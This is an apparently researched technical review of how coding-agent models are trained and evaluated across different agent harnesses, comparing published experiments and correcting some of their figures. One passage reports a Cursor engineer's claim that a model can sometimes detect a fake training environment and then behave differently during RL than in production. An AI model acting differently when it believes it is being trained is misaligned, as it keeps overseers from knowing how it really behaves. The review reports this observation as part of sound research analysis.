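Suppose a tester finds a gap between K3's scores in Kimi Code and in a harness that drops its earlier reasoning, and reference models don't show the same gap. Training would be the cause, but the gap wouldn't show that Moonshot used only one harness. Moonshot may have varied the tools, prompts and control loop while always keeping the earlier reasoning in the history. Poolside also trained Laguna with its earlier reasoning always visible, so the Laguna models may have the same weakness.

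### Co-design or variety

Cursor argues for co-design as a way to minimize "train-test mismatch", the difference between the conditions a model learns in and the conditions it works in. The Batch lists Cursor's editor as the way to get Composer 2.5, so training in OpenHands would help Composer customers only if the skills carried over to Cursor. Co-design can also produce abilities that a model wouldn't learn in a generic harness, such as Composer's ability to summarize its own work.

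A mismatch between the training environment and the product may do more harm than wasting some training. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one, and then behaves differently during RL than in production. If so, training in a poor imitation of the product would reward behavior that customers never see. Cursor has since extended this argument to users, who are much harder to simulate than computers, and now also trains on real user sessions, producing a new checkpoint every five hours.

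Poolside stresses that its customers use the same tool interface, chat template and control software as the model does in RL. If Poolside changes the product, it changes the training environment too. This helps while training continues, but a released model stays fixed while its harness may change every week. After enough updates, even the native harness differs slightly from the one the model trained in. Designing the model and harness together is therefore safest for a company that retrains as often as Cursor does. Other companies need models that can tolerate some changes to the harness, even if they support only one product.

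Developers who favor training in a variety of harnesses point out that customers choose their own. The MiMo team observes that people select or build harnesses for different needs, and concludes that a model must cope with harnesses "unseen during training". Moonshot sells access to K3 through an API and also releases the weights, so it can recommend Kimi Code but can't require it. A company in that position loses sales if its model works well only in its own harness. Poolside also releases the weights of XS.2, which may be why it included other harnesses in the SFT data.

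Whether it is better to train in one harness, as Cursor does, or in many, as KwaiKAT does, depends mostly on how much practice in one harness helps or hurts in another. If skills carry over freely, either approach gives up little. If time spent training in other harnesses doesn't improve performance in the shipped one, the right mix depends on which harnesses customers use. The developers' reports don't resolve this, because none of them compares two otherwise identical models, one trained only in the shipped harness and one trained across several.

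Developers can also combine varied training with training in a single harness. Poolside trains on a small, varied set of demonstrations, then runs a long RL phase in one harness. Its account fits two possible outcomes. The demonstrations might be enough to teach the model that tool definitions differ and that it has to read them. Or the model might lose this habit during RL, since nothing in a single harness rewards it.

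### How far a disclosure goes

A direct statement can establish harness-specific training where benchmarks can't. Nobody needs a 2-point native advantage, with its thousands of tasks and its rival explanations, to conclude that Composer 2 and Laguna did their RL in their developers' own harnesses. But a disclosure doesn't reveal whether the model came to depend on that harness. Only tests in other harnesses can show that, and the scores that developers publish rarely come from a harness new to the model:

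| Model | Harness in RL | Harness for the developer's own agentic coding scores |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Cursor | Cursor |
| Laguna M.1 and XS.2 | Poolside's production harness | pool, Poolside's terminal agent |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenHands and others | Claude Code |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes, according to the commentary | Kimi Code, Claude Code or both, depending on the benchmark |

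KAT-Coder is the most telling case, because generalization across harnesses is a central aim of its training. KwaiKAT evaluates every model in Claude Code, which keeps the conditions equal, but Claude Code is one of the harnesses KAT-Coder trained in. A high score there therefore doesn't show whether the model generalizes to other harnesses. Moonshot does quote one leaderboard result for K3 in mini-SWE-agent, which isn't on the commentary's list.

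Developers rarely report how much of their training used each harness. Poolside's figure of 1.3 billion tokens is an exception, but it covers only SFT. KwaiKAT's list of black-box harnesses ends with "and etc." and doesn't include the number of runs in each. That description would fit both a model with 95% of its runs in Claude Code and 5% spread over four other harnesses, and a model with equal shares, though the two would probably show quite different score gaps.

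A developer's account of its own training may also leave out what the model learned earlier or from other models. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model, and could have inherited habits from it. Much of Laguna's SFT data consists of trajectories from an open-source teacher model. The final version of KAT-Coder was trained to match the token probabilities of five specialized models on its own attempts. In each case, some of the model's habits may come from a harness that its developer never used.

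Cursor, Poolside and KwaiKAT also have products to sell. Tight integration is a reason to buy Cursor's editor, and robustness is a reason to use KAT-Coder in whatever harness a customer already has. Specific engineering details deserve more trust than general claims like these. Cursor would have little reason to invent a shadow backend, whereas "improved generalization in internal evaluations" is an easy claim for Poolside to make. Admissions of weakness, such as Moonshot's warning about K3's reasoning history, are usually more credible still. That warning is specific enough for outsiders to test, though it also steers customers towards Moonshot's own harness.

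## Fine-tuned open models moved out of their training harness

In a small experiment, *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) fine-tuned one open model twice, once on trajectories from mini-SWE-agent and once on trajectories from OpenHands, then ran both versions in both harnesses. None of the developers in the previous section compared otherwise identical models trained in different harnesses. Because each version's training harness is known, the scores show how well a gap between harnesses would have revealed it.

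### One model, two training harnesses

The starting model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. A stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, acted as the teacher and attempted GitHub issues in each harness. Peng and colleagues kept about 12,000 successful trajectories per harness and applied the same SFT recipe to both sets. These are the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified:

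| Trained on trajectories from | Tested in mini-SWE-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Each model scores far higher in the harness it trained in, so the gaps can't be explained by one harness simply being better for both. The difference between the two models' gaps is (57.9 − 19.0) − (28.0 − 53.5) = 64.4 points, which is far beyond noise on 500 tasks. This figure overstates the specialization of either model because each serves as the other's reference and both are specialized, so it is the sum of the two specializations.

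The design supports a causal claim because Peng and colleagues chose the training harness themselves and held the starting model, teacher, source of tasks, number of trajectories and recipe constant. Nobody tuned either harness to these two models afterwards. Chance is also unlikely to explain the result. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs across 78 setups, each evaluated three times.

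The experiment can't show which feature of the harness lowered the scores. A teacher works differently in a bare shell than with editing tools, so the two sets of trajectories probably differ in length and style as well as in notation. The teacher may also have solved somewhat different issues in each harness.

Peng and colleagues suggest that OpenHands trajectories transfer slightly better (28.0% against 19.0%) because they contain richer tools and more structured observations. Their table has only four scores, which is weak evidence for this explanation. Averaged over the two models, scores are 6.7 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, which accounts for most of the 9-point difference. Thangarajah and colleagues cite a report on another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, that found the opposite pattern with SWE-agent. Training in OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while the reverse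 transfer worked moderately well.

A model seems to need little data to learn whatever the OpenHands-trained model lacks in mini-SWE-agent. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues trained the same starting model on only 512 randomly chosen mini-SWE-agent trajectories, and it solved 45.8% of the tasks in that harness. The OpenHands-trained model solved only 28.0% there, although it had trained on more than twenty times as many successful bug fixes.

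Their full model, Orchard-SWE, trained on 107,185 trajectories, of which 12,213 (about 11%) came from OpenHands and the rest from mini-SWE-agent. After SFT it scored 64.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 62.1% in OpenHands, so the small OpenHands share was enough to almost close the gap. It also beat the OpenHands-only model by 8.6 points in OpenHands, though both trained on about the same number of OpenHands trajectories. This isn't a clean comparison, because the mini-SWE-agent trajectories also added more tasks and a second teacher. Still, it suggests that practice in one harness can help in another once the model knows the conventions of both, which would support training in many harnesses, as KwaiKAT does.

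### Released models in a harness new to all of them

Peng and colleagues then tested Orchard-SWE and two other open models in Kimi-CLI, a terminal agent from Moonshot that none of the three had been trained in. The scores are again from SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Score in a training harness | mini-SWE-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0% (OpenHands) | Malformed calls | Malformed calls |
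| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% (SWE-agent) or 59.8% (OpenHands) | 54.9% | 3.6% |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1% (OpenHands) | 64.3% (also a training harness) | 45.0% |

The entry for OpenSWE-32B corrects an error by Peng and colleagues, who treat 62.4% as the model's OpenHands score when they calculate its score losses. Another table in their paper lists the same number under SWE-agent. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the model, reports 62.4% in SWE-agent and 59.8% in OpenHands.

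It is also unclear whether OpenSWE-32B was trained in a single harness, as Peng and colleagues describe it. Fu and colleagues collected trajectories in "OpenHands or SWE-Agent". Their training curves end at different points for the two harnesses, after about 484 and 544 steps, which suggests that they trained a separate model for each. If so, the scores of 62.4% and 59.8% both come from models tested in the harness they were trained in, and don't measure transfer. Peng and colleagues could have tested either version, so the loss is 4.9 or 7.5 points in mini-SWE-agent and 56.2 or 58.8 points in Kimi-CLI.

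The choice of outside harness matters far more than this correction. A tester who tried only mini-SWE-agent would have called OpenSWE-32B fairly robust, while one who tried only Kimi-CLI would have found it almost useless.

Peng and colleagues attribute Orchard-SWE's 45.0% to the variety in its training data, including the second harness. They may be right, but the three models differ in too many ways for the audit to establish this. OpenSWE-32B was trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on about 13,000 trajectories. Fu and colleagues excluded from training any step that led to an error message, so the model imitated only calls that its training harness accepted. It may never have been able to follow unfamiliar tool definitions well. Orchard-SWE started from a model that already had general post-training, and was trained on eight times as many trajectories.

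The missing control is each starting model's score in Kimi-CLI. If Qwen2.5-32B-Base also solves almost nothing there, then fine-tuning it into OpenSWE-32B failed to add the ability to solve tasks in that harness, rather than removing an ability it already had.

Some of OpenSWE-32B's fragility is also unrelated to the harness. When Peng and colleagues kept using mini-SWE-agent but switched to a version of the benchmark with other programming languages, OpenSWE-32B's score fell from 54.9% to 28.7%, and Orchard-SWE's fell from 64.3% to 51.0%. A model that generalizes poorly to new tasks may well generalize poorly to new harnesses too, and training in more harnesses would fix only part of the problem.

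Scale-SWE produced malformed tool calls in every harness except OpenHands. It was fine-tuned from the Instruct version of the model that Orchard-SWE started from, so instruction tuning evidently doesn't prevent this kind of failure. Fine-tuning may have left the model able to write tool calls in only one notation, or the test may have used a chat template or parser that didn't fit the model. Peng and colleagues don't break down the rejected calls, and measuring how well Scale-SWE can code outside OpenHands would require a rerun with a more tolerant parser.

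### Fine-tuned models next to their bases

The study by Thangarajah and colleagues includes the control missing from the Kimi-CLI test, which is its main strength. They built a layer, called DCAS, that intercepts a harness's requests and sends them to a different model without changing the harness. They used it to run four fine-tuned models and the two models they were fine-tuned from. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified in percent, with the change from the starting model in brackets.

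| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B (base)** | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 (doubtful) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B (base)** | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
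| Nebius-30B | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego and Nebius-30B were trained on OpenHands trajectories, SERA-32B on SWE-agent trajectories, and Nex-N1 on a wide mixture. The OpenHands scores for the fine-tuned models and the second base model were previously reported. The other scores come from Thangarajah and colleagues' own runs.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning causes the divergence between harnesses, because the spread from best to worst score is smaller for every base model than for any fine-tuned one. The table shows this difference in spread when it is measured in percentage points. Qwen3-32B has a spread of 21.0 points, and the three models tuned from it have spreads of 27.8 to 44.2. Nebius-30B has a spread of 29.3 points, compared with 13.6 for its base.

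But a model that scores 29% at best has few points to lose, and the comparison changes when scores are measured as proportions. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B keeps 28% of its OpenHands score, while SWE-Lego keeps 71%, SERA-32B 49% and Nex-N1 31%. By this measure, fine-tuning made all three models less sensitive to the change of harness, though Nex-N1 only slightly. Nebius-30B became more sensitive, keeping 41% where its base model kept 56%.

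The score for SERA-32B in the OpenHands column is probably a SWE-agent score. Shen and colleagues report 54.2% for the model, which they trained on SWE-agent trajectories and which they say works best with SWE-agent's exact formats. The 49% is therefore best read as a share of its score in the training harness. Without the doubtful figure, SERA-32B has three scores, all in harnesses it wasn't trained in, and they span 9.4 points. Qwen3-32B's scores in the same three harnesses span 15.2 points, so the claim of a wider spread is wrong for SERA-32B even in percentage points.

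Comparing how much each model gained in each harness is more informative. SWE-Lego was trained only in OpenHands, yet it gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). The gap between its scores in the two harnesses shrank from 21.0 points before training to 15.0 after, though someone who saw only the final gap might have blamed the OpenHands training for it. The gain may have been larger in mini-SWE-agent because Qwen3-32B was so poor at working in a bare shell that almost any practice as an agent helped.

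Nebius-30B fits the usual explanation much better. It was also trained in OpenHands, and its gap between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent grew from 11.2 points to 29.3. The two models differ in their starting point and the details of their data, and the table doesn't show which of these differences matters.

Fine-tuned models outperformed their own base models in every case except SWE-Lego in OpenCode, though the size of the gain varied by harness. A user of OpenCode, for example, would still be better off with Nebius-30B than with its base model. Thangarajah and colleagues write that every fine-tuned model "degrades" in at least one foreign harness, which is true relative to the model's best score.

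Fine-tuning may also have lowered the model's score outside its training harness in the Orchard experiment. The model trained in mini-SWE-agent scored 19.0% in OpenHands, and Peng and colleagues list the starting model at 22.0%. However, Fu and colleagues report 22.0% for the Instruct version of that model, not the Thinking version, so the baseline may be misattributed.

### Scores that are really parser and context failures

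SWE-Lego scored only 8.4% in OpenCode mostly because OpenCode's parser could not read SWE-Lego's tool-call notation. Most runs therefore contained no usable action. The base model scored 18.4% in the same harness, so it must have produced readable calls at least some of the time. Fine-tuning apparently replaced its working notation with a notation OpenCode could not read. Training in one harness did cause this damage, but the score is almost no evidence of how well SWE-Lego would fix bugs in OpenCode if a small program translated its calls.

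SERA-32B and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code. Both were trained with a limit of 32,768 tokens, while Claude Code has a hard-coded output limit of 32,000, which left almost no room for the prompt. Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context windows by rescaling how they encode positions in the text. The table gives the scores after this change, without which Nex-N1 would have scored zero in Claude Code, the harness where it did best.

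They also tried Codex but left it out. Their proxy translated the requests without reporting errors, yet Codex froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced a patch. A less careful evaluator could have recorded this as a 0% resolve rate.

### Do models learn a harness's way of planning?

Thangarajah and colleagues theorize that fine-tuning also teaches a model the planning conventions of its training harness. Some are explicit, such as Claude Code's requirement that the model write a plan before it edits anything. Others are implicit, such as how the model divides up its work, when it stops exploring and starts editing, and how it responds to a failed command. On this theory, a model moved to another harness could still code but would plan in the wrong style for it.

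A first check was to ask two of the fine-tuned models to write a plan before starting. Nebius-30B gained 2.4 points in Claude Code and 2.2 in OpenCode, and Nex-N1 gained 2.0 and 1.8. This is weak evidence that a lack of planning is the main problem. Nex-N1 does well in Claude Code and badly in OpenCode, so a plan should have helped it much more in OpenCode if that were true.

The next experiment varied who wrote the plan. The model carrying it out was always Qwen3-Coder-30B, in Claude Code:

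| Source of the plan | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The model itself | 48.2% |
| A 480-billion-parameter Qwen model | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on settings |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The best plans added 15 points, more than the 8.4 points that SWE-Lego loses when it moves from OpenHands to Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues take this as a sign that planning could explain much of such a loss. But the planner had up to 500 turns to explore the repository, so a plan from Claude Sonnet could give the bug's location and describe the fix. Part of the 15-point gain probably comes from a stronger model doing the hardest part of the job.

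The experiment also used only one harness, so it doesn't show whether planning explains a cross-harness gap. Good plans presumably help in OpenHands too, and planning could explain the gap only if it helped more in the unfamiliar harness than in the familiar one.

Thangarajah and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on their 576 successful Claude Code runs, collected with another model, GLM-4.7. A version trained only on the planning turns scored 53.8% in Claude Code, up from 42.8%, with no plan requested at test time. A second version, trained on both planning and execution, scored 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with one.

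The paper interprets the first result as evidence that the model had absorbed implicit planning conventions, since it had never seen an edit during fine-tuning. But planning in Claude Code can involve a long exploration of the repository, so the planning turns may also have taught the model how to search and read files with Claude Code's tools, which could explain the result more simply. Training one version on execution alone and another on deliberately bad plans would help separate the two explanations. The paper lists both as future work.

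The last test moved the second version into harnesses it hadn't trained in. Because the base model ran in the same harnesses, this is the before-and-after comparison that score gaps call for. All of these runs were without a plan:

| Harness | Before fine-tuning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training harness) | 42.8% | 52.8% | +10.0 |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | +1.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | +3.8 |

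Thangarajah and colleagues describe the result as "a structural skill that transfers". Their headline gains are larger, at 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent, but they come from comparing the fine-tuned model with a plan to the base model without one. When both models get a plan, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points, compared with 7.6 in Claude Code. Some of the benefit probably carries over, at least to mini-SWE-agent. But most of the gain without a plan stayed in the training harness, and 1.6 points is well within the noise.

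A raw gap between harnesses can also understate the effect of training. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 3.2 points lower in Claude Code than in OpenCode, and afterwards it scored 5.2 points higher. Training had shifted the difference by 8.4 points, but someone who saw only the final scores would have seen a gap of 5.2. With SWE-Lego, the raw gap would have overstated the effect of training.

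The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher in a newer version of Claude Code, with updated tool definitions, than in the version it had trained in. It scored 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one. This should reassure companies whose harness changes after the model's release, but the base model has no score in the newer version, so some of the increase may come from improvements to Claude Code.

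Planning clearly affects how many issues a model resolves, but the evidence that it explains the gaps between harnesses is much weaker. As Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge, harnesses that plan differently also differ in their tools, parsers and context handling. At least the parser failure in OpenCode has a simpler explanation than planning.

### Varied training with uneven results

Nex-N1 is the hardest case for inferring narrow training from a score gap, because its reported training data is broad. *Nex-N1* (2025), by the Nex-AGI team, describes trajectories from more than 200 agent frameworks, ranging from single agents to hierarchies with 34 parts, in seven tool-call formats. The team claims that the model generalizes strongly across harnesses, including OpenHands and Claude Code.

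Thangarajah and colleagues' own test supports the claim for Claude Code, where Nex-N1 scored 50.8%, about the same as its previously reported 50.5% in OpenHands. But it scored only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. From the 35-point spread alone, a reader would have guessed that Nex-N1 was trained almost entirely in a harness very like Claude Code.

Nex-N1's 200 frameworks may be less varied than they sound. According to *Nex-N1*, the team ran the agents in one piece of software, where each agent follows the same basic loop and treats any subagent as another tool. The team then converted the recorded trajectories into the different call formats. The resulting data varies widely in prompts, tools and notation, but perhaps much less in how the loop behaves and how results are returned. Mini-SWE-agent, as Thangarajah and colleagues describe it, has no tool-calling interface, and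 quite possibly few of the frameworks resembled it. Nex-N1 was also trained for many kinds of work besides coding, so its coding data may have been even less varied.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that mixing harnesses in the training data is not enough to close the gap, but one model is weak evidence for that. Orchard-SWE trained in just two harnesses and did well in both, but it solved 45.0% of the tasks in Kimi-CLI. The gap may depend on whether the training data includes a harness similar to the one in which the model is later used.

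Training in a single harness can also go unnoticed. Nebius-30B was trained only on OpenHands trajectories and lost just 3.7 points in Claude Code, about what one might expect from noise. An unfamiliar harness can even raise a score if it is good enough. Peng and colleagues trained a personal-assistant agent, Orchard-Claw, that solved 59.6% of its tasks at least once in three attempts. With a stronger harness, ZeroClaw, at test time, the same model solved 73.9%. A gain of that size would have hidden any dependence on the training harness.

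### Why the losses may not carry over to larger models

Almost all of these results come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of models with about 30 billion parameters. SFT trains a model to reproduce every tool name and bracket, so it may tie the model to one notation more tightly than RL does. A small model may also have less general ability to help it adapt when the notation changes. Even the much larger Qwen3.5-397B occasionally called tools that OpenHands doesn't have when Peng and colleagues tried it as a teacher in that harness, and they had to discard those trajectories.

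It is also unclear how much of the loss better translation between model and harness would remove. Unreadable calls account for most or all of the loss for Scale-SWE and for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, but nobody has published a count of such calls for the two models in the Orchard experiment.

SERA shows that the format of tool results matters as well as the format of the model's calls. Shen and colleagues warn that a different harness, or even a subtle change in formatting, makes their model significantly worse. To let people use it in Claude Code, they wrote a proxy that converts Claude Code's tools into the SWE-agent tools the model was trained on. The proxy also has to convert file paths, and the tool results must match the training format down to the spacing and the layout of directory listings. Otherwise, the model can get stuck repeatedly checking an edit that has already succeeded. Its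 calls may all be valid while this happens, so counting parser errors would miss the problem.

An evaluator could also use a proxy like this to measure how much of the gap comes from the interface, by running the same model in Claude Code with and without the proxy. Shen and colleagues built the tool for users and don't report that comparison.

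## Reinforcement learning in one harness and in many

Nearly all the losses in the previous section followed supervised fine-tuning. RL might tie a model less closely to one notation, because the model writes its own calls instead of copying them. But RL training in a single harness could still entrench that harness's conventions.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage

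*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *r* is the attempt's reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the text of the attempt more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If two of eight attempts pass, the passes get +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

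### Eighteen harnesses out of 243

*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison between RL in one harness and RL in many. The paper divides a harness into five components and creates three versions of each, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write the alternatives.

| Component | Base version | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
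| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules inside a product description, or inside a story with roles |
| Tools | Plain names such as `execute_bash` | Related names, or meaningless ones, both with useless extra tools added |
| Observations | Raw output | Output wrapped in server details, or in XML |
| Context management | Full history | A summary plus the last five turns, or the last three turns plus a summary in a file |
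| Control loop | No set procedure | A compulsory plan, or a plan plus a progress check every three steps |

Five components with three versions each give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained in 18 of them, chosen by an orthogonal design, in which every pairing of versions from any two components occurs equally often. Any two components have 3 × 3 = 9 such pairings, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. It must also be at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11, so 18 is the smallest number possible. Each pairing occurs in two of the 18 harnesses. For example, two combine meaningless tool names with a compulsory plan.

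The comparison models trained only in the base harness, with the same number of attempts. Bai and colleagues tested all the models in 18 combinations that none had trained in, and in Claude Code. The combinations are the easier test for the varied models because those models had already trained with every component version. Besides GRPO, the experiment used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three benchmarks.

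| Model and algorithm | Tested in | Untrained | RL in one harness | RL in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | New combinations | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| | Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO | New combinations | 19.3 | 35.1 | 38.7 |
| | Claude Code | 24.5 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, GRPO | New combinations | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| | Claude Code | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
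| Qwen3-30B, PPO | New combinations | 30.8 | 36.3 | 41.1 |
| | Claude Code | 32.0 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

RL in one harness raised the average in every row, so it didn't simply teach the model the base harness's habits at the expense of everything else. RL in many harnesses raised the average further, by 2.5 to 8.7 points in Claude Code.

In two cases not visible in the averages, single-harness RL left a model scoring lower in Claude Code than before training. On JobBench-Easy, a set of professional office tasks, the 4B model scored 6.78% untrained, 5.79% after GRPO in one harness and 14.83% after varied GRPO. On PinchBench, the 30B model went from 51.48% to 50.25% with one harness, and reached 59.78% with 18. Drops of about a point could easily be noise, and scores rose in the other ten comparisons of this kind, so the large differences between single-harness and varied training are better evidence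 than these drops.

Training in many harnesses also barely lowered the score in the base harness. On ClawGym-Bench, the 30B model trained with GRPO in 18 harnesses scored 59.6% in the base harness, and the model trained only in that harness scored 59.8%. The first model had made only about one in eighteen of its training attempts there, so most of what it learned in the other harnesses must have carried over.

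The size of the advantage depends heavily on which single harness it is measured against. Bai and colleagues trained the 4B model separately in three other harnesses, and its average score in Claude Code ranged from 32.7% to 36.1%, compared with 28.6% after training in the base harness and 37.2% after training in all 18. So the main table uses the weakest of the four single harnesses as its comparison. The best single harness had a product-style prompt, renamed tools, a compressed history and required planning with progress checks. It may have worked well because it resembles Claude Code, or because a more awkward harness forces the model to read its instructions.

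Training in more harnesses wasn't always better. Training in all 243 did worse than training in the chosen 18, probably because the same 38,400 attempts left only about 160 per harness. Training in just three harnesses that together covered every component version gave about three quarters of the improvement in Claude Code that training in the 18 gave.

Bai and colleagues also compared RL directly with SFT on recorded trajectories. They trained models through OpenClaw with one method or the other, then ran them in Claude Code. The 4B model averaged 33.4% after RL and 35.1% after SFT, and the 30B model 36.3% and 38.1%. RL transferred no better than SFT, but SFT had an advantage unrelated to harnesses if a stronger model produced its trajectories.

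The training tasks are mostly general workspace tasks, such as research, scheduling and file handling, with some coding. These tasks require a wide range of tools, so renaming the tools may do more harm than in bug fixing, where a shell can do nearly everything.

### Training in whole products

Training in finished products is closer to what KwaiKAT and Moonshot describe, but it changes every component at once. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in ZeroClaw, a lightweight relative of OpenClaw, and trained a second copy in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. These are the success rates on ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks:

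| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

The model trained only in ZeroClaw gained 13.5 points there and 4.6 in Codex. These gains are nearly the same as a proportion of its starting scores, at 42% and 38%, although in points most of the benefit seems to have been limited to ZeroClaw. Adding the other two harnesses to training brought large gains in both and a small one in ZeroClaw.

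Both copies went through SFT and then RL in their assigned harnesses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Yu and colleagues also report that the three-harness model scored 21.1% in Codex after SFT alone. RL added the remaining 11.4 points, more than half of the total gain in that harness. They also found that RL changed which tools the model chose. In ZeroClaw, generic shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of its calls as the model switched to dedicated tools, the habit KwaiKAT wanted to encourage.

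*ClawGym II* compares models trained by RL in OpenClaw, in Claude Code, and in both. The mixed model matched or slightly beat each single-harness model in that model's own harness. Since all three runs used batches of the same size, the mixed model got half as much training in each harness as the single-harness model did, which suggests that training in one harness helped in the other. Alternatively, the single-harness models may have stopped improving, so that their extra training made no difference. The comparison includes no third harness, so it can't show transfer to an unfamiliar one.

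The gain from RL varies widely between harnesses, even for the same model. Le and colleagues summarize results from *Polar* (2026), which introduces software for running RL through unmodified harnesses. Separate RL runs with Qwen3.5-4B raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in Pi, 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.6 in Qwen Code, each measured in the harness used for training. Qwen's developer also makes Qwen Code, so the model may already have known that harness well. Much of the gain in Codex may have come from learning its conventions, though the gains alone can't confirm either explanation.

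Mixing harnesses in training can also produce almost no improvement. *HarnessBandit* (Wei, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with only 2 billion parameters on general workspace tasks in six harnesses. When all six were shuffled into every batch, the model scored 0.331 out of 1 on PinchBench, run in OpenClaw, compared with 0.330 before training. Training on a mixture of just OpenClaw and Codex raised the score to 0.493.

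Their alternative uses one harness per update and chooses the next one using two measurements. "Learnability" is the average size of the advantages in a batch, which is near zero if most groups had uniform results. "Transferability" is how closely the update's direction in parameter space agrees with recent updates from the other harnesses. The scheduler favors harnesses with a high average of the two, with some randomness so that it never drops one completely. This raised the PinchBench score to 0.506.

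The scheduling itself may not explain the benefit. Over the run, the scheduler picked each harness between 21 and 32 times, when an even split would have been about 25. The benefit could instead come from keeping each batch to one harness, and a control that rotated through the six would have tested this. The shuffled model also scored exactly zero on the writing tasks, where the untrained model averaged 0.483, so it may have had a more specific problem than poor transfer.

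The models were tested in ClawEval's own control loop, which was not among the six training harnesses. There the untrained model averaged 0.534, the model trained on the two-harness mixture 0.490, the model trained on the six-harness mixture 0.510, and the scheduled model 0.556. Training a small model in six harnesses can therefore lower its score in a seventh.

### Comparing rewards within a harness or across harnesses

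With several harnesses, GRPO needs a rule for which attempts belong in one group. Le and colleagues, whose before-and-after tests of Qwen3-8B came up earlier, compared two. Let *r*ₓₕᵢ be 1 if attempt *i* at task *x* in harness *h* passes the tests, and 0 if it fails. The rules are

Within: *A*ₓₕᵢ = (*r*ₓₕᵢ − *μ*ₓₕ) / (*σ*ₓₕ + *ε*)

Cross: *A*ₓₕᵢ = (*r*ₓₕᵢ − *μ*ₓ) / (*σ*ₓ + *ε*)

Within computes the mean and standard deviation over attempts at one task in one harness, and Cross computes them over all attempts at the task across harnesses. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero.

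Suppose four attempts at a bug in OpenHands all pass and four in Aider, a chat-based coding tool, all fail. Within gives all eight an advantage of zero. Under Cross, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the OpenHands attempts get about +1 and the Aider attempts about −1. The model now learns something from the task, but part of what it learns is that OpenHands is the easier harness. Training also makes whatever the model did in Aider less likely, without reinforcing anything better there.

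Under Within, 55.1% of the 5,543 recorded attempts had an advantage of zero, while under Cross none did. Le and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the harness from the advantage alone. It beat its baseline by 4.5 percentage points under Cross and by almost nothing under Within, so Cross carries information about the harness into training.

The choice made little difference to the trained models' scores. Averaged over the four training harnesses, Within gained 0.48 points over the SFT model that both started from, and Cross gained 0.77. In the fifth harness, a minimal loop, Within changed by −0.03 points and Cross by +0.13. These changes were all much smaller than the 7.13-point gap between OpenHands and Aider.

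The experiment could not reliably have detected transfer on this scale, so it doesn't show that multi-harness RL fails to transfer. Le and colleagues estimate that a true difference in the fifth harness had to reach about 0.9 to 1.1 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The test would probably have missed the gain even if all of it had carried over.

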